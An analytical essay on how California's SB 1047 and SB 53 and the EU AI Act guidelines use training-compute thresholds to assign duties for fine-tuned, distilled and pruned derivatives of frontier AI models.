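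Li (2024), in *'Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, wrote that the bill held the original developer liable for misuse, although no developer can predict every use of a model. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The three organisations wanted the law to assign each party responsibility according to what it can technically do and how it affects end users. They objected in particular to the duty to identify tests that would give assurance about covered model derivatives.

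The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, arguing that the bill didn't require anyone to predict every use, only to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of catastrophes. That is a fair reading, and the final text is more lenient towards developers than the one Mozilla had criticised. In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk with "reasonable care" to prevent such risk. Brookings noted that the new standard was probably less rigorous but had centuries of case law behind it. The ransom note comparison also fails, because a ransom note is not a critical harm and a word processor contributes almost nothing to the crime.

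The amendments did not resolve Mozilla's objection to the testing of derivatives, though. Under the final bill, a developer's protocol still had to include a procedure for evaluating whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and nobody can test every version that strangers might make. A developer could have tested a sample of plausible modifications, including deliberately harmful ones, but a court would have had to decide whether the sample was large enough. Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that standard evaluations for critical harms did not exist yet. The bill partly addressed this by comparing a developer with its peers, but without established tests, the peers might all be doing too little.

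Defenders of the bill argued mostly from timing, since the developer is the last party able to withhold a model before strangers modify it. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, argued that an open release cannot be undone, citing an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images against its terms of use. thezvi said that the proposal to end the developer's responsibility after any fine-tuning at all would leave almost no rules for open models, since developers could add precautions that are trivial to undo.

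This is the better argument for abilities a model already has when its developer releases it. The developer trained the model, has the means to test it, and alone decides whether to publish the weights. The argument is weaker for abilities that a modifier adds later with data the developer never saw. For those, the duty could only have meant testing what the model might be able to do after further training, up to the 3 × 10^25 threshold.

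### What the amendments settled and what they left open

Before the final amendments, SB 1047 was unclear about whether the "kill switch" requirement covered models the developer no longer controlled. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether or not they still controlled it. Wiener had written a month earlier that the duty ended when the developer lost control. Brookings explains that a June amendment had limited shutdown to controlled derivatives but had not put the same limit on "a covered model." Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, the text supported Wiener's reading as well as his opponents'. The final amendments applied the limit to covered models too. Li claimed that the requirement would devastate open-source development, and Lofgren claimed that no entrepreneur would build on a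 model its developer could switch off. Under the enrolled bill, neither claim fits downloaded copies, though a business that used a model through the developer's servers could still lose access, as it can with any hosted service.

People who made only small modifications to a covered model had no duties under SB 1047, even though some modifications produced a derivative however small they were. Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, which confuses the models it covered with the people who had duties. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained that developers had to report incidents in any derivative of their models, but the final text did not require this.

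SB 1047 expected developers to plan for the removal of their models' safeguards, but it covered only critical harms, and a developer that had taken reasonable care was not liable. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, was therefore half right when it said in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that a developer would be liable for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even when a third party had bypassed the model's safeguards.

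No amendment could settle whether companies would stop releasing open weights. Opponents feared that Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, would stop releasing their weights to reduce its liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Lofgren expected the same and cited a July 2024 federal report that advised monitoring open-weight models but not yet restricting them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without overburdening open development. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder to the extent that a jury found it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities.

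Defenders added that negligence law already created that risk. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between software companies and their users usually limit negligence claims. Such contracts would do little to limit a claim by the power grid operator in the example, who never agreed to one with the developer. But the firm was right that the bill went further than existing law. It added yearly audits and penalties tied to training costs, and it gave a state official the power to seek an injunction. It is hard to say how much these additions would have deterred a careful company, because the governor vetoed the bill before anyone had to comply.

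### The governor's objection to size thresholds

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected to how the bill selected models. The message does not mention open-weight models, derivatives or who should be responsible for a modified version.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks, without considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, possibly without waiting for Congress, but he wanted a law based on evidence about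 how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

The complaint about small models applies more to distilled versions of a covered model than to fine-tuned ones. A specialised fine-tune is as large as its parent, and SB 1047 was at least meant to reach it through the original developer. A distilled student is the kind of small, specialised model that Newsom described, and the bill did not cover it. The bill also did not cover a small model trained from scratch on, for example, biological data.

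The bill's update mechanism would not have fixed this, because the state agency could not change the dollar amounts. A dangerous model that cost $5 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. This makes Newsom's remark that regulation must adapt to the technology more persuasive than the bill's yearly reviews might suggest.

However, Newsom's argument is a better case for a wider law than for no law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature could lower the threshold, but that would burden the smaller companies whose innovation Newsom also wanted to protect. It could add a lineage test, which would cover a small model because of the model it was made from. Or it could base coverage on tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers can't run until a model is at least partly built. Newsom didn't choose among these options,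 and he offered no evidence that a law covering only some dangerous models would give people a false sense of security.

Newsom's suggestion that the law should look at how people deploy a system suits a hospital or a bank better than the stranger in the example, who has no licence to lose and runs the model on a private machine. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi objected that the state would have no way to enforce rules on use against users. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

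## How SB 53 adds later training to the operation count

After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In its 11 September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers must publish documents and report incidents, but the law does not ban any release.

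SB 53 adds the computing operations used in later training to those of the original run, rather than treating derivative models as a separate category. The total determines whether a model exceeds the law's threshold. This works well when one company does all the training, but less well when a second company modifies the model, because the law is somewhat unclear about whose operations the second company must count.

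### The wording of the three definitions

SB 53 defines its terms in section 22757.11, which AGORA reproduces. Subdivision (i) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, a general-purpose design and many possible uses. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

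Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has "used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power on it to meet the specification in subdivision (i). Subdivision (j) defines a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', was over $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also follow the risk plan it publishes, which the law calls a framework, and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report.

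### Adding up one company's own training

A developer that pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, which exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A law that counted only pre-training would miss this model. Subdivision (h) also counts operations the developer intends to use, so the company is a frontier developer from the start of pre-training if it already plans the reinforcement learning. If it planned only 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and later decided to continue past the threshold, it would become a frontier developer when it changed its plan.

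Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts rather than changing weights. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, writes 15 trillion tokens of attempts, and trains on the most useful 3.3 trillion. At two operations per weight to produce a token and six to train on one, producing the attempts takes 3 × 10^25 operations and training on them takes 2 × 10^25. If only the training counted, the total would be 8 × 10^25 and the model would fall outside the law. The statute doesn't directly address whether producing attempts counts, so a developer would have good reason to argue that it doesn't. But that argument would be hard to win, since a model can't do reinforcement learning without making attempts, and the statute counts computing "for" reinforcement learning.

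The total also grows from release to release. A model that starts at 9 × 10^25 operations and receives an update of 4 × 10^24 every three months reaches 9.8 × 10^25 after two updates and 1.02 × 10^26 after three. The third update makes it a frontier model, even though that update may barely change what the model can do. The law firm Nelson Mullins says in a compliance guide that once a model becomes a frontier model, the duties for it stay in place even if the developer uses less computation later.

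Branching is harder. The developer in the next table makes three products from one base model.

| Version | Further training | Total for that version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 9 × 10^25 |
| Coding version | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Medical version | 8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Chat version | 5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^25 |

The developer has used 1.23 × 10^26 operations altogether. If each version's total includes only the training that produced that version, the coding version is the only frontier model. This is the natural reading, because the definition concerns the computing power used to train a particular model, and the coding run contributed nothing to the medical version's weights. An aggressive regulator could argue that the total must include "any" further training the developer applied to the preceding model, which here means all three rounds. The chat and medical versions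 would then also be frontier models because of training that contributed nothing to their weights, a result the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

For the same reason, a company's total computing budget does not determine whether it is a frontier developer. A laboratory that trains ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each has used nine times the threshold in total but is still not a frontier developer.

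### A startup that fine-tunes another company's model

A startup might download an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. The fine-tuning would cost about $14,000 at the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour. The startup's own operations would be a ten-thousandth of the threshold, but the total for the resulting model would be 2.0001 × 10^26.

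On one reading, the startup is a frontier developer. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and the model exceeds the threshold once the original run is counted, so the startup has trained a frontier model. A reader argued this in a comment on *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control from shortly before the bill's final passage. The reader quoted the sentence that adds the original run to later fine-tuning and asked why a company that fine-tunes wouldn't have to include the original run.

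The newsletter had taken the opposite view, the own-computation reading. On this reading, the person, "not someone else", must have used more than 10^26 operations, so the law places no obligations on companies that fine-tune another company's model.

The text favours the own-computation reading. Subdivision (h) depends on what "the person has used", and the startup has used 10^22 operations. Covering the startup would require saying that it also "used" the other company's computation by building on its weights, which stretches the word a long way. A weaker argument is that the whole-history reading makes the condition about use nearly redundant, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet it automatically. The condition would still have some effect, because "intends to use" also covers developers whose runs are unfinished.

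The bill's background supports the same reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". A startup with a $14,000 budget does not have that access. The legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

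Most law firms have given more cautious advice. Kilpatrick Townsend's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (2025) tells companies that "train or substantially modify" large models to treat the law as a priority and to reconstruct the computation used for training and post-training. Nelson Mullins advises clients to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which covers New York's nearly identical definition, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether doing so brings them under New York's law.

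Other advice leans towards the own-computation reading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells an organisation to look at whether "its current training" exceeds the threshold. It says the New York law doesn't cover companies that merely host, license or build applications on other people's models, but doesn't mention fine-tuning among these activities. In National Law Review's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Mintz told startup founders that SB 53 was unlikely to apply to them directly. But Mintz also described the test as 10^26 operations *or* $500 million in revenue, when revenue alone never brings a company under the law.

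None of these notes gives a reasoned opinion on the startup's case. A lawyer risks little by telling a client to check, and several of the notes shorten the definition in a way that hides the problem. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both describe a cumulative total without mentioning that it counts only later training "the developer applies".

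Those words also protect the original developer. If a company releases an open-weight model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and other people add 10^25 to their own copies, the count for the company's model stays at 9.5 × 10^25. Without the reference to the developer, a regulator could argue that their training had pushed the company over the threshold.

The own-computation reading has a cost. Say one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 8 × 10^25. The result has had 1.7 × 10^26 operations of training and is probably a frontier model, but neither company used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on it. SB 1047 had a similar hole for split training, but it was smaller. Under that bill a modifier became responsible at 3 × 10^25 operations if its run cost enough, while under SB 53 a modifier has to run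 more than 10^26 itself. (The European Union instead compares the modifier's computation with a third of the original run's.)

### What the revenue test does

The dispute over the startup matters more for big companies in other industries than for startups. Nelson Mullins describes the civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, as applying to large frontier developers. If a court adopted the whole-history reading, the startup would owe a short report but face no fine for failing to file it. A bank with $2 billion in revenue that ran the same $14,000 fine-tune would become a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework covering biological weapons and models that escape human control. This odd result is another argument for the own-computation reading.

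The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers, and warns that the revenue test could discourage them from training frontier models. On the newsletter's reading of the law, such a company can avoid the duties by licensing and customising someone else's model. Out of Control predicts that this will become the usual practice and that California will then legislate against it.

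A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and those that share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue is large if a company with $2 billion in revenue owns it. Steptoe, another law firm, warns that affiliates could include major investors, but an investor with a small minority stake would not normally control the company. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $800 million in 2027 doesn't become large until January 2028.

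Computation and revenue measure different things, and the combination has drawn criticism. A model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", as Out of Control puts it, though the author also grants that exempting smaller firms keeps compliance costs from protecting the incumbents. The gap between the tiers is wide. A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish seven facts about its model:

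- its own website;
- a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the supported languages;
- the kinds of output;
- the intended uses;
- any general restrictions on use.

Nothing on that list concerns a model's dangers. If such a company released the weights of a very capable model, people who wanted to build on it could learn from the mandatory report which languages it supports, but not whether anyone had tested whether it could help with chemical weapons.

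### Distilled students, pruned students and machine-written data

The 50-billion-weight student in the earlier example was trained on a teacher's chemistry solutions, using about 3 × 10^24 operations. Its total does not include the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26, because the statute adds an earlier run only when the developer applies further training or another material modification *to* the earlier model. The teacher is "preceding" in time, but writing the solutions did not change its weights. If the developer had started from a small open-weight model instead of random weights, the student's total would include the small model's original run, but still not the teacher's.

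The result changes if the developer prunes the parent to 50 billion weights and then trains the remainder on the parent's answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations. This looks like a material modification of a preceding foundation model, so the total is 1.25 × 10^26 operations and the pruned model is a frontier model. That is about 40 times the total for the student that started from random weights, although the two models are the same size and might perform equally well on the chemistry test.

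A developer could argue that a model that has lost 95 percent of its weights is a new model rather than a modified one. This argument is stronger if the developer keeps only a few of the parent's layers and trains the rest from scratch, and weaker if it removes weights gradually and retrains after each cut. The statute has no test for this, so it is unclear at what point between these cases a model becomes new. A developer that wants certainty can avoid the question by starting from random weights.

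The operations a teacher uses to write training material don't matter for the chemistry student, since adding the teacher's 2 × 10^23 still leaves the total at about 3 percent of the threshold. They can matter for a bigger model. The developer that pre-trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and then did reinforcement learning could instead have a separate trillion-weight model write the same 15 trillion tokens in advance, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and then fine-tune its own model on the best 3.3 trillion with another 2 × 10^25. Both methods use the same number of operations, but in the second the writing happens outside any training run. If the writing doesn't count, the total falls from 1.1 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

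The statute can be read to include or exclude the computation used to generate training text. The total "shall include" the original run and later training, which doesn't rule out other things, and a developer who trains on machine-written text has arguably trained the model "using" the computation that produced the text. But everything the statute names is work done on the model itself, so a court would probably count only that work. In that case, a developer close to the threshold could stay below it by generating its data separately.

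### "Substantially modified" versions

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals might add only 10^22 operations to a total of 2 × 10^26, but it could still be a substantial modification, because "substantially modified" doesn't refer to computation.

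The statute doesn't define the phrase. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when they have modified a model enough to require a new report, so each writes its own test. A company could base its test on changes in dangerous capabilities, or on a number of operations, in which case removing the model's refusals would not require a report. The statute doesn't clearly rule out the weaker test. The company must follow the test it has published, and if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

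Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report on substantially modified versions of their models, but they have no framework in which to explain what they mean by "substantially modified". Nelson Mullins suggests defining the term in an internal policy that mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. That is sensible, though outsiders would not see the policy.

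On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as both its frontier AI framework under the California law and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI still bases its management of severe risks on its older Preparedness Framework, which overlaps with the new one in places. Anthropic has proposed a federal law, applying only to established frontier developers, that would require them to update a model's system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards, if they "substantially modified" the model.

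A law that enforces a company's own text depends on how clearly the company writes. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a company defined "substantially modified" loosely, it would invite the same kind of dispute, and the company would be the first to interpret its own definition.

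If a laboratory distills a small model from its flagship's answers and sells it under the flagship's name with "mini" added, customers may well think of it as a version of the flagship. Legally it probably isn't a *modified* version, because the laboratory trained new weights and left the flagship unchanged. A "mini" made by pruning the flagship would be a modified version if the laboratory's criterion treats pruning as substantial.

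### What the original developer owes for strangers' versions

Out of Control objected that the clause on modified versions doesn't specify who made the modifications. If an unaffiliated third party substantially altered an open-weight model, the original developer might have to update its report to cover a version it knew nothing about. Out of Control proposed a sentence exempting such changes, but the legislature did not add it.

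The fear seems overstated for versions that strangers release. The duty to report arises when a frontier developer deploys a version, which means making it available to a third party. A developer does not deploy a file that somebody else altered and uploaded. The harder case is a customer that fine-tunes a frontier model through the developer's own service. The developer then makes the altered model available, at least to that customer, and whether it owes a report depends on the developer's own criterion.

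The clause also treats companies unevenly, because it covers a frontier developer's modified version of "an existing frontier model" even if another company made the original. A cloud company that has trained one frontier model would apparently have to report on a heavily fine-tuned version of someone else's, while a startup that released the identical version would not.

Compared with SB 1047, SB 53 gives the original developer few duties after others take over its model. Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers. The cybersecurity part of the framework it requires covers only unreleased weights.

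The earlier example, in which a stranger fine-tuned an open-weight model and did $600 million in damage to a power grid, would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. It would not meet SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage. Even at $1.2 billion, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the stranger directed step by step would not qualify. If the model ran the attack alone, the original developer would probably have to report it within 15 days of learning about it, because releasing the weights had materially contributed to the harm. The developer could argue that the incident concerned the stranger's model and not one of "its" frontier models.

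SB 53's exclusion for public information is narrower than the vetoed bill's. Under the vetoed bill, a developer could apparently invoke the exclusion by pointing to a small distilled model that gave the same instructions. SB 53 accepts only a source "other than a foundation model". A general-purpose distilled model is a foundation model at any size, so the developer of the original model cannot use the distilled model's answers to claim the exclusion.

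### The smaller models that dropped out of the bill

An earlier version of SB 53 also covered smaller models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), under the July text a company became a "large developer" by training one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then applied to its foundation models in general, whatever their size. It had to publish a transparency report for each new one, and its safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk.

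Under that text, a company that distilled a small model from its own flagship would have had to publish a report on the small model too, or explain why it was harmless enough to leave out. This was an effective way to cover a company's own distilled models, because no one had to find out how the company had made them. It would not have covered a model distilled by a different company that had never trained a large model.

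The September amendments removed foundation models below the threshold from the bill's requirements. The committee's later analysis lists this among the changes legislators made in response to opposition, along with raising the revenue cutoff from the $100 million the committee had proposed in July to $500 million. The only remaining provision for smaller models encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving them.

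The legislature also dropped a requirement to report risks from developers behind the frontier. The July text required the Attorney General to alert the legislature and submit a proposal if the office concluded that less wealthy developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted law contains only the legislature's finding that such developers' models may become dangerous and may need another statute, and it gives no official a specific duty to monitor for that.

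### The review of definitions due by 1 January 2027

The nearest substitute is a yearly review by California's Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department must report to the legislature on what changes, if any, the law's three main definitions need. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the operation thresholds itself, and the July text of SB 53 gave similar rulemaking power to the Attorney General. The department can only advise, so Orrick points out that the thresholds may not keep pace with changes in training techniques.

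In principle, the department could recommend a measure other than a count of operations. The governor's working group had urged policymakers to be ready "to change the metrics altogether", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected recommendations that might include the capabilities of models. The committee's reason, which applies directly to distillation, was that more efficient training may reduce the computation needed to make a model capable of catastrophic harm.

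However, the statutory instructions favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A lineage test for distilled models is hard to verify because outsiders can't easily tell which model's answers a student model was trained on. Developers can't run capability tests before training. The cumulative count is also hard to verify and apply, since outsiders rarely know how much reinforcement learning a model has had, and someone modifying a model may not know the size of the original training run.

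The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model directed at models "at the frontier", which doesn't obviously include a distilled model five points behind its teacher. If Congress adopts a definition, the department must align its own with it as far as the law's purposes allow. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also uses 10^26 operations.

The department could more easily propose clarifications, which the legislature would have to enact. One could state that a modifier counts only its own operations, which would settle the startup's case. Another could state whether writing training data counts.

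## The European Union's one-third rule for companies that modify a model

California's definition leaves unclear whether a modifier has to count the original developer's operations and whether writing training data counts at all. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against model developers, has answered both questions in guidance. A recital of the Act says that companies can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that happens. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, provide a test for this. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

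### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, meaning the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. As a rule, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is a thousandth of the American one, so the Act covers many more models. Its safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

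Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of its version only if it significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. Only the modifier's own computation counts toward that third.

The table applies this test to two models from the earlier examples, the trillion-weight parent and a 50-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

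| Original model | A third of its training | The modifier's training | Share of the original | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 | 100 billion tokens, 3 × 10^22 | 1% | No |
| Ordinary, 3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 | 4 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes |
| Systemic risk, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | 1 trillion tokens, 6 × 10^24 | 5% | No |
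| Systemic risk, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | 7 trillion tokens, 4.2 × 10^25 | 35% | Yes |

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the modifier in the second row spent about $1.7 million and the one in the last row about $58 million.

Developers often keep the size of their training runs secret, so the Commission added a fallback threshold for a modifier that can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The second figure would have been ten times lower under the Commission's first proposal, which set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

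When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier. Control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer usually keeps that control, so it could be the modifier.

### What the new provider has to do

The modifier in the second row must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm), give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation or appoint a representative, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

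This paperwork covers only the modification. The documentation describes what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and summary concern the 4 trillion tokens it added, not the 10 trillion that the original developer used. Recital 109 of the Act describes the modifier's documents as a complement to the existing ones. This limit is sensible because the modifier of a downloaded model rarely knows what the original developer trained it on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also presents the limit as support for innovation.

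The modifier in the last row has many more duties because the original model has systemic risk, and the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

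When the Commission describes these safety duties, it doesn't repeat that a modifier's duties are limited to the modification. Such a limit would probably be unworkable, because the only way to test the modification is to test the modified model. The Commission justifies these duties by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the risk. A modifier can try to show that its version isn't among the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added.

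### Why the line is a share of the original

The Commission's argument for a relative threshold starts from the rule of thumb used earlier, and also given in its annex, that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training on the same text therefore takes more computation for a larger model. If the original run and the modification both train all the weights, the number of weights cancels out, and the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

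A fixed computation threshold lets developers train a small model on more text than a large one before they cross it. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is enough to train the trillion-weight parent on 5 trillion tokens, but the 50-billion-weight model on 100 trillion, ten times as much text as in its original training. The Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of their number of weights. It added that a lower threshold for small models shouldn't discourage people from modifying them, because modifying them also takes less computation.

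The disadvantage of the one-third rule is that its threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model, as did the 25 percent limit dropped from SB 1047. A company modifying a model trained with 10^27 operations could use up to 3.3 × 10^26 without becoming a provider. That could be enough to add many new abilities, even if they made up a modest share of the model's total.

### What the Commission counts, and what that means for distillation

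For an ordinary model, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a cumulative total that generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
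| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Not required |
| Training separate models that grade the answers | Not required |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not required |

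In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100, including the 90 it discards.

Counting the compute used to generate training text can determine whether a modifier is a provider. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the trillion-weight parent on machine-written text, as in the SB 53 example. Generating the text takes 3 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuning takes 2 × 10^25. The fine-tuning alone is 17 percent of the original run's compute. Including the text generation raises the share to 42 percent, above the one-third threshold, so the modifier becomes a provider. Under SB 53, the text generation probably wouldn't count.

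The wording of the exception for public data suggests that the modifier could put all the machine-written text online, leave out the compute used to generate it, and fall back to 17 percent. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but it is weak for text the developer generated itself.

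The 50-billion-weight student trained on a teacher's chemistry solutions has a total of about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, including those the teacher used to write the solutions. This is about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission expressly excludes the teacher's own training, which would have brought the total to twelve times the threshold.

The student is still a general-purpose model, because its total compute is far above 10^23 floating-point operations. Its developer therefore has the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data, whereas the enacted American laws would impose no duties on a company that had trained nothing larger. The developer does not have to test whether the student can help with chemical weapons unless the Commission designates the student as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can do that for a model of any size whose capabilities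 or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The one-third rule may not apply to a laboratory that distills its own flagship. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation, quantization and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. On that view, a "mini" version would share the flagship's systemic-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final text with the April 2025 working paper, the one-third line applies only to other companies, so the original developer never creates a new model by further training. But a student model that starts from random weights has its own pre-training run, and the laboratory could argue that this began a separate lifecycle. That argument is much weaker for a pruned version of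 the flagship.

### Problems with the rule

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. Its FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models instead of building their own, and that those making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened". The Commission calls the criterion forward-looking because it expects modifiers to use more computation over time. That may happen, particularly with reinforcement learning, but original training runs are growing too, and the threshold for modifying a model rises with the computation used to train it.

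More seriously, the amount of computation is a poor guide to some of the changes that matter most. A run as small as the medical fine-tune in the earlier example could remove a model's refusals. The Commission could in principle still treat the result as a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines this way. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third, so a company that makes a smaller modification has reason to assume that the provider obligations don't apply to it.

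*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from the researchers Hacker and Holweg, who would classify modifications by type. They treat system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. This would cover the removal of refusals no matter how little compute it took. It would also cover a small round of feedback training that made a model more polite, and someone would have to judge which fine-tuning adjustments are minor. Counting operations is cruder, but a company can do the calculation before it starts.

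The threshold also depends on whether the modifier knows how much compute the original model's training took. A company that knows the trillion-weight parent took 1.2 × 10^26 operations can use 4 × 10^25, or about $56 million of compute, before it becomes a provider. If the parent's developer chose not to publish that figure, a company that doesn't know it and can't estimate it becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about $4.6 million. The same trillion-token fine-tune would therefore give safety duties to the second company but not the first.

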